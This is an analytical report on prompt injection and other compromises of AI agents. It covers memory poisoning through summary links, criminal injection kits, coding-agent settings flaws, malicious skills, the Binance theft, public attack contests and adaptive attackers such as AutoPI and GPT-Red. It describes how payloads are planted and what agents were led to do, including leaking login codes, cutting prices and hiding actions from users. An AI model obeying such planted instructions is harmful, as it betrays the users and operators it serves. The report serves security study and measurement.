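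Zscaler's measurements all come from the sandbox, although it describes its results as showing "measurable real-world impact". The OECD's AI incident monitor includes AI-generated summaries, and one of these, in *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), goes further and states that the two campaigns caused financial losses. Zscaler's post identifies no victim and no loss. Anyone who counted harmful incidents from the monitor's summaries would mistake an attempt for actual harm.

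### How one click can affect later conversations

Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were using "Summarize with AI" buttons to plant favourable notes about themselves in assistants' memories. A kettle seller, for example, could add such a button to a buying guide. A shopper who clicked it would get the expected summary, but the button would also plant a note favouring the seller in the assistant's memory.

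The button links to an AI assistant, and the web address contains a complete prompt. Clicking it opens the assistant and submits the prompt as though the shopper had typed it. The prompt is a request to summarize the page and then remember this seller as a trusted source on kettles. If the assistant complies, it saves a note alongside the shopper's real preferences.

Three weeks later the shopper starts a new conversation and asks which kettle to buy. The software around the model adds the saved notes to the prompt, including the one about the seller. That note looks like the shopper's own preference, so the model may recommend the seller. The seller's page doesn't have to be open, and the shopper may have forgotten visiting it.

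This method falls between direct and indirect injection. The instruction arrives as the user's own message, but the user didn't write it and may never have read it. A defence that treats only web pages and tool results as untrusted would therefore miss it.

Microsoft looked at AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind, from 31 companies in fields such as finance, health and legal services. Some asked the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source, and others also tried to save whole passages of marketing copy to its memory. All of them came from real businesses rather than hackers or scammers, and one of those businesses sold security products.

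Many of these companies may see the practice as ordinary marketing. Microsoft traced it to free tools, including a code package and a website that generates the links. The tools' makers advertise them as an "SEO growth hack for LLMs". A marketing employee could add such a button without knowing much about prompt injection, so similar wording on many sites doesn't imply a coordinated attack.

Microsoft demonstrated the method with a fictional website. After one click, the site appeared in an assistant's saved memories as a trusted source, which is evidence that the assistant complied at least in saving the note. Microsoft didn't report how many people clicked the real companies' links, how many assistants saved a note, or whether anyone received a worse recommendation. Its example of an executive who signs a multimillion-dollar contract on a manipulated assistant's advice is hypothetical.

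Microsoft found that the method's effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. The count of 31 companies trying the method is probably too low, because a search of email traffic misses buttons on pages that nobody shared by email.

The OECD's monitor also exaggerated this finding. The AI-generated summary in its *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026) refers to more than 50 companies, apparently giving the number of prompts as the number of companies.

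### Injection tools for sale

Articles in August 2026 about criminals building tools for indirect injection are based on research by the email security company Proofpoint. Its *Notes from Underground*, published in July, describes advertisements on closed criminal forums for programs that generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages containing hidden instructions. Subscriptions started at about $150 a month.

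The calendar tool puts its instruction in what looks like a meeting agenda. Some calendars add an invitation before the recipient accepts it, so an assistant that summarises the day's meetings could read the instruction without the user opening anything. In Proofpoint's example, the instruction is to upload data to an address the attacker controls and then delete the instruction itself. The web tool can put a similar instruction in an advertisement, for instance in an image's description.

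Some of the products may not work. One PDF contains instructions for an agent to send out every spreadsheet it can find, but they are in a part of the file that an agent might never read. Proofpoint calls it debatable whether an agent would process them as the seller intended. Antivirus scanners did not flag the file, which contained no malicious code.

Proofpoint calls these methods "still experimental" and had not seen criminals use such hidden text regularly or on a large scale. It suspects that most have little reason to switch while tricking people still works so well. *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) also notes that Proofpoint had not established that the methods were widely exploited. The advertisements are good evidence that someone is developing tools and hopes to sell them, but they aren't evidence that anyone has bought one, sent its output to a victim or got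 an agent to follow the hidden instructions.

Strong sales of an injection tool wouldn't show that it works. According to Check Point Research, an earlier market for chatbots built for crime grew and then shrank as buyers found them technically weak. One of them, WormGPT, had more than 19,000 paying customers, whose payment details leaked when someone breached the service. Check Point also found that criminals talked more and more about running their own models, but most who tried it went back to commercial ones.

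Criminal forums also sell ready-made instruction files that disable a coding agent's safety rules. Buyers load these files into their own agents to get help with hacking. Including them could easily inflate a count of injection tools, which are meant to take control of someone else's agent.

At least one case of hidden instructions in a criminal email has emerged since Proofpoint's report. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, October 2026) describes a phishing campaign, analysed by the security company Barracuda, that targeted both people and their AI assistants. The email came from a public-sector address and looked like internal correspondence. Opening its password-protected attachment would lead to malware or stolen passwords. Hidden text could make an assistant describe the email as legitimate or urgent when summarising the inbox.

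The hidden text only had to make a person more likely to open the attachment, so it could help the attacker even if the assistant had no tools beyond reading email. Unlike the forum advertisements, this email shows criminals using the technique. Barracuda didn't say how widespread the campaign was, and Mascellino reports no case of an assistant obeying the text. Nothing in the article connects the email to the tools that Proofpoint found.

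## Reported compromises of agents

As far as anyone knows, most of the campaigns that security companies have found did not succeed. In other cases, attackers got into an agent, its software or the computer it ran on. These attacks happen in three different ways, although news reports tend to call them all attacks on AI. The example of the kettle-shopping agent can illustrate each one.

| Type of compromise | In the kettle example | What could stop it |
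|---|---|---|
| Text persuades the agent | A hidden sentence gets the agent to order the wrong kettle | A model that ignores planted instructions, or a limit on what it can buy |
| Malicious code alters the agent | Someone adds a password stealer to the agent's search tool | Checking the tool's code before installing it |
| An intruder uses the agent | Someone who controls the shopper's laptop has the agent order kettles for them | Keeping intruders out, or asking for fresh proof of identity before a purchase |

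An attack depends on a mistake by the model only when it works by persuading the model with text. A password stealer in a search tool runs whether or not the model trusts the tool's output, and an agent can't easily tell whether its owner or an intruder is typing.

### Settings files that a coding agent trusts

A programmer who joins a software project usually starts by copying its repository, the folder that holds its code. The repository may also contain files for a coding agent. Claude Code, for example, reads a file called CLAUDE.md at the start of each session and, according to Check Point Research, treats the contents as authoritative instructions. Another file holds settings that the harness applies without input from the model. Keeping the settings in the repository gives everyone on a team the same setup, but it also lets anyone who can change the project change what the agent does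 on a colleague's computer.

In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) first tested how an attacker could use hooks, which are commands that the harness runs automatically at certain moments. Programmers use them for tasks such as tidying the code after every edit. The researchers added a hook that opened the calculator app, a harmless stand-in for malware, whenever a session began. Claude Code asked whether they trusted the folder. When they clicked yes, it opened the calculator without asking again, although it normally asks before running a command. Anthropic responded by making the warning clearer.

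The next flaw, CVE-2025-59536, didn't require even that click. (A CVE number identifies a publicly known software flaw.) A project can list MCP servers for the agent to use and the command that starts each one. Claude Code was supposed to ask the user before running these commands, but an attacker could use the project's settings file to approve the servers in advance. When Donenfeld and Vanunu started Claude Code in such a project, the calculator opened on top of the question about trust before they had answered it.

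The harness ran the command without involving the model, so a model better at resisting prompt injection would have been no safer. Anthropic fixed the flaw on 22 September 2025, 19 days after learning of it, by making the harness wait for the user's approval regardless of the project's settings. In December it fixed a third flaw, which let a project send the user's API key to an attacker's server before the user had answered the question.

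Donenfeld and Vanunu report no victims, and they published only after Anthropic had fixed all three flaws. The fixes still depend on the user's answer, and someone who has just copied a project to work on it has good reason to click yes.

Settings files can also leak secrets without an attacker. Claude Code saves the commands a programmer has approved in a settings file, and some of these commands contain passwords. Check Point Research searched about 46,500 published code packages and found that 428 included this file by accident. Roughly 33 of the files, or about one in 13, held working credentials. Anyone who downloaded one of those packages could have used the credentials, but the finding doesn't show that anyone did.

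### Worms that spread through code

Programmers build much of their software from packages of ready-made code downloaded from public collections. In November 2025 a self-copying program, or worm, called Shai-Hulud infected hundreds of widely used packages and tens of thousands of repositories. It stole passwords for cloud services and developer accounts as it moved through companies' build pipelines, the automated systems that assemble and publish software.

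Check Point Research calls the Shai-Hulud worm the biggest single event in the "AI software supply chain", but the worm didn't depend on AI. A company would have been a victim whether a coding agent or a programmer installed the infected package. The number of infected repositories therefore doesn't measure how many agents were compromised.

The Megalodon campaign involved agents more directly. After the worm's code became public in May 2026, copycats hit more than 5,500 repositories in a single afternoon. According to Check Point Research, they also planted malware inside Claude Code and other AI coding tools, where it survived a restart of the computer. Check Point doesn't explain how, but a hook could do this by making the harness restart the malware each time the programmer opened the agent. The agent would otherwise work normally, so the programmer might not notice.

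Check Point's researchers treat this as confirmation that the risk they had found in configuration files was real. If their account is right, attackers see agents' settings as a good place to hide. That doesn't show that anyone exploited CVE-2025-59536, because malware already running on a computer can usually edit the settings directly, without getting past a trust prompt. The figure of 5,500 counts repositories, and the researchers don't say how many agents the campaign altered.

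Another worm, GlassWorm, hid in code editor extensions and copied itself into MCP packages across more than 150 repositories. It used invisible characters to hide code from human reviewers, rather than instructions meant for a model. Its operators also used an AI tool to write commit messages that made the changes look routine.

A poisoned MCP package could also feed the model false results, because the package supplies the agent's tools. Check Point Research says worms like GlassWorm add MCP servers and steal API keys, but it doesn't report that GlassWorm sent instructions to a model.

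LiteLLM, the gateway whose keys many intruders tried to steal from decoys, has also had a real compromise. The compromise exposed all the login credentials the gateway was handling for its customers. Those credentials alone wouldn't give a thief control of the customers' agents.

### Malicious skills and extensions

OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that people extend with skills from an online store. In a campaign called ClawHavoc, someone placed 44 malicious skills in the store. Users downloaded them more than 12,500 times, and each download secretly installed a program that steals passwords, according to Check Point Research.

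This is one of the clearer cases of harm to people who use agents. The number of victims is uncertain because one person may have downloaded several of the skills, and some downloads may have come from security researchers or automated copying. If each victim installed three, for example, there were about 4,200 victims. Check Point Research doesn't say how many passwords the thieves collected or what they did with them.

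A skill can contain code as well as instructions for the model. The password stealer was malicious code, so once it was installed, the thieves did not need to persuade the model. They exploited the store, where users expected to find useful additions to their agent.

Researchers at Check Point, which sells protection for AI systems, also examined 221 OpenClaw skills. They found that 70% asked for more credentials than they needed and 43% contained patterns associated with command injection, in which text supplied by an outsider runs as a command. These figures are weak evidence of how many skills are malicious, because a careless programmer can write a skill with both problems and the researchers don't say whether they chose the 221 at random.

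The same chapter of its report includes malicious AI coding extensions that collected code from an estimated 1.5 million developers, and a fake "OpenAI privacy filter" on the model-sharing site Hugging Face that installed malware and was downloaded 244,000 times before researchers caught it. Both had far more potential victims than ClawHavoc, but the attackers were using people's interest in AI to get them to install malware. The filter wasn't an agent, and the extensions were spyware whether or not they also contained a model.

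### Amazon Q and Cline

In two other cases, attackers combined malicious code with instructions to a model. In July 2025 someone got a change into the public source code of the Amazon Q extension for Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor. Amazon's build system had an access token with too many permissions, and the company released the altered extension as version 1.84.0. The added code was supposed to start Amazon's command-line agent and tell it to delete the user's files and cloud resources.

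Amazon's security bulletin attributes the lack of damage to a mistake in the attacker's code that kept the destructive instruction from reaching the agent. Users did receive the malicious code, but the incident doesn't show whether the agent would have obeyed the instruction. The attacker may not have needed the agent, since code running in an extension can often delete files by itself.

Cline, a coding agent, used a Claude-based agent to sort bug reports posted on its GitHub page. In February 2026, the security researcher Adnan Khan publicly showed that an instruction in the title of a bug report could make this agent run an attacker's code. The attacker could then tamper with files that Cline's release system would later reuse, and steal the token for publishing new versions.

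Cline closed that route, but eight days after Khan's post someone used a stolen publishing token to release an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program. Cline withdrew it after about eight hours, but until then it installed OpenClaw on the computers of people who downloaded it. OpenClaw isn't malware, so the direct damage was small, though the attacker could have used the same token to release a password stealer.

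Cline confirmed that the token was stolen. Khan believes the thief found the demonstration and copied it, though the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the unauthorised release. If Khan is right, this is a rare case in which prompt injection against a working agent led to the compromise of other people's computers. The people who installed the bad version were still victims of malicious code, because the injected text had manipulated Cline's own agent, which they had never dealt with.

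### How the thieves reached Binance's wallets

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, the largest theft in which a victim's own AI tool is known to have played a part. Outsiders could follow the money because anyone can inspect transfers on a public blockchain. TRM, a company that traces cryptocurrency, counted about $6.36 billion leaving wallets on ten blockchains, most of it in about 20 minutes, according to the Associated Press's *Blockchain intelligence firms link North Korea to $6.3B hack on Binance* (2026). Most of what is known about events inside Binance comes from a report the company published on 3 November.

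The break-in began in June, when an engineer on the team that runs Binance's wallets clicked a malicious search advertisement. It led to a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program that installs other software on Macs. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's passwords. But the attackers had already learned what the engineer did and who the engineer's colleagues were.

In September the attackers approached a second engineer through a job site, posing as a company that was hiring. According to *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026), they held two rounds of interviews and shared a social media account full of personal photos to gain the engineer's trust. Near the end of the second interview, they asked the engineer to download a coding assignment onto a work computer. Setting up the assignment ran hidden malware, which replaced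 part of a legitimate development tool and let the attackers send commands to the machine.

On 20 October the attackers used this computer to get into an internal AI tool, and through it they compromised the computers of two more employees. One was the new machine of the engineer from June, where they found a token that allowed its holder to deploy containers (packaged programs) on Binance's systems.

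Nine days later, they logged in to the other employee's computer, used the stolen token to deploy a container, and ran a script against the service that authorises transfers from Binance's wallets. Within four minutes, five wallets had sent 233 million XRP. The thieves also took other cryptocurrencies.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* that Binance and its partners had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion by 3 November. That left about $3.5 billion missing. The company promised to cover its customers' losses, and it had replaced 98% of the affected token assets by 31 October, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026). The FBI and two blockchain analysis companies attributed the theft to TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group, but North Korea denied it.

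### What Binance's AI tool contributed

The news reports describe the tool's role in different ways. Constantin first writes that the hackers used it "to take control of the exchange's wallets", but the timeline later in the article says they used it to reach two developers' systems. The Korea Herald's *Binance says fake job interviews, AI tool used in $6 bln theft* (2026) calls it a springboard to the deployment token. The timeline and the Korea Herald's description fit Muncaster's account, in which the tool helped the attackers move from one employee's computer to two others. The attackers carried out the theft nine days later, using a stolen token and an ordinary script.

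It is still unclear how the tool helped the attackers. If it was an agent that could run commands on engineers' computers, they may have used the second engineer's account to tell it to run some. If it read notes or files that employees shared, they may have planted an instruction there for other employees' agents to find, which would be indirect injection. If it distributed plug-ins, they may have used it to send out a malicious one. Each of these possibilities would put the case in a different row of the table at the start of this discussion.

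The first explanation seems the most likely, because the attackers already controlled an employee's computer and could have used whatever access that employee had. Binance also rebuilt the tool together with its access controls, which suggests that the tool let one employee reach too much, though a careful company would probably do the same after any break-in of this size. A log of the requests the tool received and the actions it took could settle the matter. It would also show whether the tool was an agent at all, since "AI tool" could mean something simpler.

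Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, thinks the case matters because of the AI tool. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Segal says the other steps were all familiar: a poisoned installer, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and a permission that was too broad. "None of it required a model," Segal said. On this view, companies have worried about what hackers could do with AI but have given too little thought to what hackers could do with the AI companies have already installed.

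Segal is right that the tool was the new element, but the attackers may not have needed it. They had months of access, a list of names and a trusted colleague's computer, and might have reached the same two employees by sending them a file from that colleague's account. The theft would also have been much harder, and might have failed, if the deployment token had been less powerful or the engineer's computer had blocked unapproved code. Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra made a similar point to Muncaster about controlling what employees can download and run.

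Landymore (2026) blames AI for a different reason in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*. ("Vibe coding" means having an AI write software from loose descriptions.) The engineer who clicked on the advertisement in June had been trying to install a popular AI coding tool. But the malware was in Homebrew, which programmers use to install all kinds of software, so someone looking for a photo editor could have made the same mistake. Binance also caught that infection, and although the infection gave the attackers useful information, the access they used in October came from the fake interview.

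The $6.3 billion therefore shouldn't be counted among losses from prompt injection. It is better evidence that an internal AI tool with broad access can help an intruder who has already broken in.

### Why vulnerability databases miss these cases

OWASP's round-up for early 2026 listed eight major incidents involving AI, and only one had a CVE number. This is to be expected, because a CVE entry describes a flaw in specific versions of a named product so that users know what to update, and many compromises of agents don't involve such a flaw.

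The ClawHavoc skills were malicious by design. The store could remove them, but updating OpenClaw wouldn't have cleaned an infected computer. At Binance, the attackers used stolen credentials and a tool that only Binance ran, so no other company had anything to update. In The Korea Herald's quotation from Binance's report, "zero-day malware" describes malware that security software failed to detect. Such malware doesn't require a zero-day in the usual sense, which is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

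Every current model is prone to some degree to obeying instructions planted in the text it reads, so there may be no safe version of an agent to recommend. A developer who blocks one route for the attack can describe that route in a CVE entry, but if the agent runs on the developer's servers, users may have no update to install and may never hear about the problem.

Vulnerability databases work better when the problem is in a particular release. Amazon Q's altered extension received the identifier CVE-2025-8217 because users of version 1.84.0 needed to replace it. Check Point Research notes that the US government added a flaw in Langflow, a program for building agents, to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. Anyone studying agent security through that catalogue would see attacks on the software around the model and very few on the model's judgement.

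The number of CVEs can also grow without any attacks. Donenfeld and Vanunu's work on Claude Code led to two CVEs, with no known victims. If more researchers examine coding agents next year, the count will probably rise even if criminals lose interest in them.

### What incident registers count

AI incident registers have broader inclusion rules, so they cover cases that have no CVE number. The OECD's monitor draws on news articles, and its entries exaggerated two of the campaigns found by security companies. It records both actual harm and hazards, which are events that could lead to harm. Some of its other entries show that its totals would be a poor measure of attacks on agents.

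OECD's *Binance's AI Systems Block Billions in Crypto Scams and Fraud* (2026), an entry from May, describes Binance's successful use of more than 100 AI models to stop scams. The OECD's monitor lists it under incidents and hazards, like every other entry. Someone who searched the monitor for Binance and AI could find a figure of $10.53 billion, but this is the amount of risky funds that the company reported blocking.

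In other entries, AI helped the attacker. OECD's *North Korean Hackers Use AI-Enhanced Social Engineering to Steal $100K from Zerion* (2026) describes hackers who used AI to deceive employees of a cryptocurrency company. Eight days later, OECD's *AI-Driven Attacks Fuel Major Crypto Thefts in 2026* (2026) included the same theft with two much larger ones and gave a total of more than $600 million. Neither entry mentions an agent as a victim, and adding them up would count the Zerion theft twice.

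OECD's *AI-Assisted Commit Enables North Korean Malware Attack on Crypto Trading Agent* (2026) describes an attack on an autonomous cryptocurrency trading agent. Claude Opus had helped write a change that added a malicious package to the agent, giving hackers access to users' wallets. The summary links the package to a North Korean group. The "co-authored" label on the change doesn't show whether the model chose the package or a programmer asked for it. The summary variously says that the malware enabled theft and that it demonstrated direct harm, but doesn't give an amount stolen.

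Stricter rules produce a much shorter list of incidents, but they don't make it representative. OWASP's round-up had eight incidents, which an editor selected as major cases. For its 2026 ranking, OWASP gathered thousands of records meant to cover all kinds of risk. Neither count is wrong, but probably neither is close to the number of attacks on agents.

Registers also depend on victims reporting attacks. Segal points out that an employee who runs malware during a secret job interview has a reason to keep quiet, because reporting it means admitting to the interview. (Segal doesn't claim that this happened at Binance.) A company may also have reasons to say nothing, especially if no customer lost money. Registers will therefore contain more thefts that were too large to hide than small manipulations like the kettle seller's.

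### Why surveys give even less

Surveys can cover incidents that companies never made public, but "AI incident" can mean almost anything that went wrong in connection with an AI system.

A survey that counts every kind of AI incident can make attacks on agents look more common than they are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a security company asks managers at 1,000 companies whether they had an AI incident in the past year, and 300 say yes. Of these, 180 had employees who pasted confidential documents into a chatbot, 70 were targeted by scammers who used a cloned voice, 40 had to replace keys after a single gateway like LiteLLM was compromised, and 10 had an agent that followed a planted instruction. The survey would report that 30% of companies had an AI incident, but attackers manipulated an agent at only 1%, and the 40 companies that replaced keys were all affected by the same event.

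A more careful questionnaire could separate these answers, but it still couldn't count attacks. A company that answers yes may have had one incident or fifty, and one that answers no may have had incidents it didn't notice. Companies that have just bought a monitoring product are more likely to find something, so the share reporting an incident could rise as companies buy better defences. It could also rise because more companies use agents. To tell whether agents had become more dangerous to use, researchers would need to know how much work the agents did as well as how often something went wrong.

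## Controlled tests of agents under attack

Registers and surveys depend on someone noticing an attack and reporting it, but researchers who attack an agent themselves know when an attack took place and can usually tell whether it worked. Some break into a real product and publish how they did it. Others hold a public contest or run a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that anyone can repeat on a new model.

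| Design | What stays the same | What changes | Highest level of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product demonstration | One product, usually with its real guardrails | The payload, until one works | Compliance, plus staged harm to the researchers' own accounts |
| Public contest | The models, the tasks, the attacker's goals and the place where the payload goes | The payload and the person writing it | Compliance in a simulated setting |
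| Benchmark | The tasks, and either the attacks or the method of producing them | The model or the defence | Compliance in a simulated setting |

Contests and benchmarks skip delivery, and none of the three designs measures how often real attackers try.

### Demonstrations against real products

In June 2025 Aim Labs, a research group at Aim Security, disclosed the EchoLeak exploit against Microsoft 365 Copilot. The attacker sent an ordinary-looking email, worded as if meant for its recipient. When the recipient later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieved the email along with private documents. An instruction planted in the email made Copilot put private data into the address of an image, and loading the image sent the data out. The victim didn't have to click anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said no customers had been affected.

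Two months later Brave, which makes a competing browser, tested Perplexity's AI browser, Comet. Its researchers hid an instruction in a Reddit comment and asked Comet to summarise the page. Comet followed the instruction across several websites. It looked up the user's email address, requested a login code, read the code in the user's open Gmail account and posted both the address and the code as a reply to the comment.

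Both attacks worked against products in use at the time, which makes them better evidence of real danger than a success in a simulation. But a demonstration usually gives no success rate, because researchers seldom publish how many payloads failed before one worked. It also tests a version of the product that the maker will probably change within weeks.

Some demonstrated attacks don't involve the model's judgement. The Next Web's *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* (2026) covers four attacks published in July 2026, one of which used poisoned memory. In another, Manifold Security found that any other browser extension could take control of Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent. Claude for Chrome waits for a click before it starts one of nine built-in tasks, but it didn't check whether a person had clicked. Another extension could forge the click and have the agent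 read the user's email, documents and calendar. This is an ordinary software bug that a check on the click could fix, although The Next Web attributes all four attacks to the same flaw.

Check Point Research gradually corrupted the memory of an OpenClaw agent until the agent ran a command it had refused at first. A benchmark that gave the agent this command only once would have recorded the refusal and scored the agent as safe.

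In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe an attacking model that they trained to find prompt injections. OpenAI tested it on the AI agent that runs a vending machine in its office, where the agent takes customers' messages, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red practised on a simulation, then sent the real agent a message with made-up details that seemed to come from a trusted administrator. It achieved all three of its goals, which were to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 to sell for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order. The test came close to actual harm because the agent did real things that its owners wouldn't normally want. However, most outsiders would have neither the description of the system nor the simulation that GPT-Red was given.

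### Public contests

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, has run the largest contests. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one in which participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 agents in 44 scenarios. More than 60,000 attempts, or about 3%, got an agent to break one of its rules. The attempts included both direct and indirect attacks.

A later contest covered only indirect injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 271,588 attempts by 464 people against 13 models. The contest had 41 scenarios: 18 with agents that call tools, 15 with coding agents and 8 with agents that operate a screen, mouse and keyboard. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta helped design the scenarios.

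In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The participant controls part of a marketing email in the inbox and must get the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. A program checks whether the agent took the harmful action, and in most scenarios a language model also judges whether the agent's final message hides what happened.

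Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, 8,648 times in total. The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Requiring the agent to hide the attack lowers these rates considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its final message hid the attack in only about half of those. For Claude Opus 4.5, the final message hid the attack in fewer than a quarter of the attempts where it took the harmful action. For some kinds of harm, the rate that ignores concealment is the better measure, because a user who learns from the agent's summary that a payment has already gone out has still lost the money.

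The success rate also depends on the denominator. Participants could see the agent's response to an attack before deciding whether to submit it for judging, and they submitted 67,634 attempts. The success rate was 12.8% of submissions and 3.2% of all attempts. Counting all attempts makes more sense here because it includes the attacks that participants could see had failed, but a contest that counted only submissions would make the same models look much weaker.

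Some participants produced far more successful attacks than others, so the averages depend partly on who entered. One person wrote 63 almost identical successful attacks, across 21 scenarios and nine models, using a template that tells the model it is inside a simulation with special controls.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, says that Gray Swan had run the contest five more times by August 2026. Reflection and other companies are also sponsoring a three-week contest to attack production agent harnesses. The new contest could be as realistic as a product demonstration and include enough attempts to calculate a success rate.

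### Static and adaptive attackers

Early benchmarks used static attacks, which stay the same whatever the target does. The best known, AgentDojo (2024), simulates banking, travel, Slack and office agents, and pairs each user's task with an attacker's goal. Its standard attack presents that goal as an important note that the agent should act on before continuing. A program then checks whether the attack achieved the goal.

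A fixed attack becomes a less informative test as models improve, because developers can train against it. Anthropic warns in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that fixed sets of known attacks "can provide a false sense of security". An adaptive attacker instead reads the agent's response, changes the payload and tries again.

Defences can become much less effective once attackers adapt to them. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites a study of twelve defences, most of which had originally been reported to keep attack success rates near zero. After attackers adapted, most of the twelve failed more than 90% of the time.

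Damianakis and Psounis published their adaptive attacker, AutoPI, in November 2026. A language model writes one short payload for each of 132 ways of building an injection, taken from their PIAtlas scheme. When a payload fails, the same model reads the record of what the agent did, diagnoses the failure, and revises the payload accordingly. In an alternative setting, AutoPI skips the list and repeatedly rewrites AgentDojo's standard attack.

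In 949 AgentDojo scenarios run on Qwen3.6-35B, a mid-sized open model, the standard attack succeeded in 10.4%. Rewriting the attack up to 600 times raised this to 68.2%. A rival attacker called Climbing the Hill, trained in advance by reinforcement learning, succeeded in 84.1% with only 41 tries per scenario.

Adapting the attack helped much less against Claude Haiku 5.5, a commercial model. The standard attack broke 4 of 97 scenarios, and AutoPI broke 6 after up to 529 tries at each. AutoPI's summary reports success rates "between 20% and 50%" higher than its rivals' on this model. These are relative differences, based on 6 scenarios against 5 and, on a smaller set, 6 against 4. The test is stronger evidence that Haiku 5.5 is hard to break than that AutoPI is the best attack. A stronger model than Qwen3.6-35B, which wrote the attacks, might have broken more scenarios.

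AutoPI also needs little enough computing power that an ordinary criminal could supply it. Damianakis and Psounis estimate that each attempt against Qwen takes about 0.6 seconds of GPU time, so a full run of 529 attempts takes a little over five minutes on one GPU.

OpenAI trained GPT-Red with about as much computing as it uses for the reinforcement learning of a production model. GPT-Red earned rewards for successful injections, while the models defending against it earned rewards for resisting them and finishing their tasks. Early in training, GPT-Red produced simple orders to ignore previous instructions. As the defenders improved, these stopped working and GPT-Red moved on to more elaborate attacks, including text that imitates the target's reasoning so that the target treats the attacker's plan as its own.

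Wallace and colleagues then gave GPT-Red the scenarios from the first indirect injection contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in substantially more of them than the human participants had. Wallace and colleagues note that human testers can still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

### Why one success rate misleads

Suppose that a payload works 1% of the time and that each try is independent of the others. The chance of at least one success in *n* tries is:

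1 − (1 − 0.01)ⁿ

A vendor could truthfully advertise that its agent resists 99% of attacks, even though an attacker who can keep trying would probably succeed. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is about 63%.

Independence is often a bad assumption, though. Some tasks are much easier to attack than others, which an average doesn't show. If 2% of tries succeed in half of all scenarios and none succeed in the rest, the average success rate is still 1%, but 100 tries at each scenario break only about 43% of them. In general, if a share *pᵢ* of tries succeeds in scenario *i*, the expected share of scenarios broken after *n* tries each is the average of 1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ. When the *pᵢ* differ and *n* is more than one, this is always lower than the result of putting the average *pᵢ* into the formula.

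The results for Claude Opus 4.5 in the contest show how large the gap can be. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on it in 37 scenarios, or about 324 per scenario. With a success rate of 0.5% and independent tries spread evenly, they should have broken about 80% of the scenarios. They broke 13 of the 37, or 35%. (They didn't spread their tries evenly, which may explain part of the difference.)

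Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 shows a similar pattern. VentureBeat reports that 17.8% of attacks in one setting succeeded on the first try without added safeguards. If every try had independently had that chance of success, 98% of attacks would have succeeded within 20 tries. The actual rate was 78.6% after 200 tries, or 57.1% with safeguards. Some scenarios resisted every attempt, but repeated tries still made the agent far less safe than the first-try rate would suggest.

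An attacker who learns from each failure is more likely to succeed on later tries, which raises the overall chance of success. Products can reduce that chance by suspending an account after several suspicious messages. Outside the laboratory, attackers often don't find out why a payload failed, or even whether an agent read it.

Independence also fails when one payload reaches many agents. Suppose 100 shoppers' agents, all running the same model, open the kettle seller's page. If a payload's 1% success rate comes from chance in the model's responses, one shopper will be affected on average, and there is a 63% chance that at least one will be. But if the 1% is an average over 100 payloads, one of which always works on that model while the other 99 never do, a seller who picks a payload at random has a 99% chance of affecting nobody and a 1% chance of affecting all 100 shoppers. The average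 number of victims is the same, but the second kind of failure is much harder to notice in advance and much worse when it happens.

When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks against the same models, those on the Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time. A payload that has worked once is therefore far more likely to succeed than the average attack in the contest.

### Results for current models

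Developers now publish injection results with many of their new models, but the tests differ so much that the figures shouldn't be ranked against each other.

| Model | Test | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Repeated tries without safeguards (VentureBeat) | 17.8% after one try, 78.6% after 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Adaptive attacks on coding, 200 tries per scenario (Digital Applied (2026)) | 2.09% |
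| Claude Fable 5 | The same test | 0.41% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | AutoPI, up to 529 tries per scenario (Damianakis and Psounis) | 6.2% of scenarios |
| GPT-5.6 | Replay of human attacks from the 2025 contest (Wallace and colleagues) | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 | GPT-Red in the same contest's scenarios | Below 4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Adaptive attacks, 150 tries per scenario (Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026)) | 40% of scenarios |

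Digital Applied, a digital agency, took the figures for Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 from Anthropic's June 2026 system card. Fable 5's rate is a fifth of the older model's, which is an improvement if the test was the same. The remaining risk depends on what the 0.41% measures. If it is the share of scenarios that attackers broke within 200 tries, attackers would rarely succeed. If it is the share of individual tries that worked, an attacker would have a 56% chance of at least one success in 200 independent tries.

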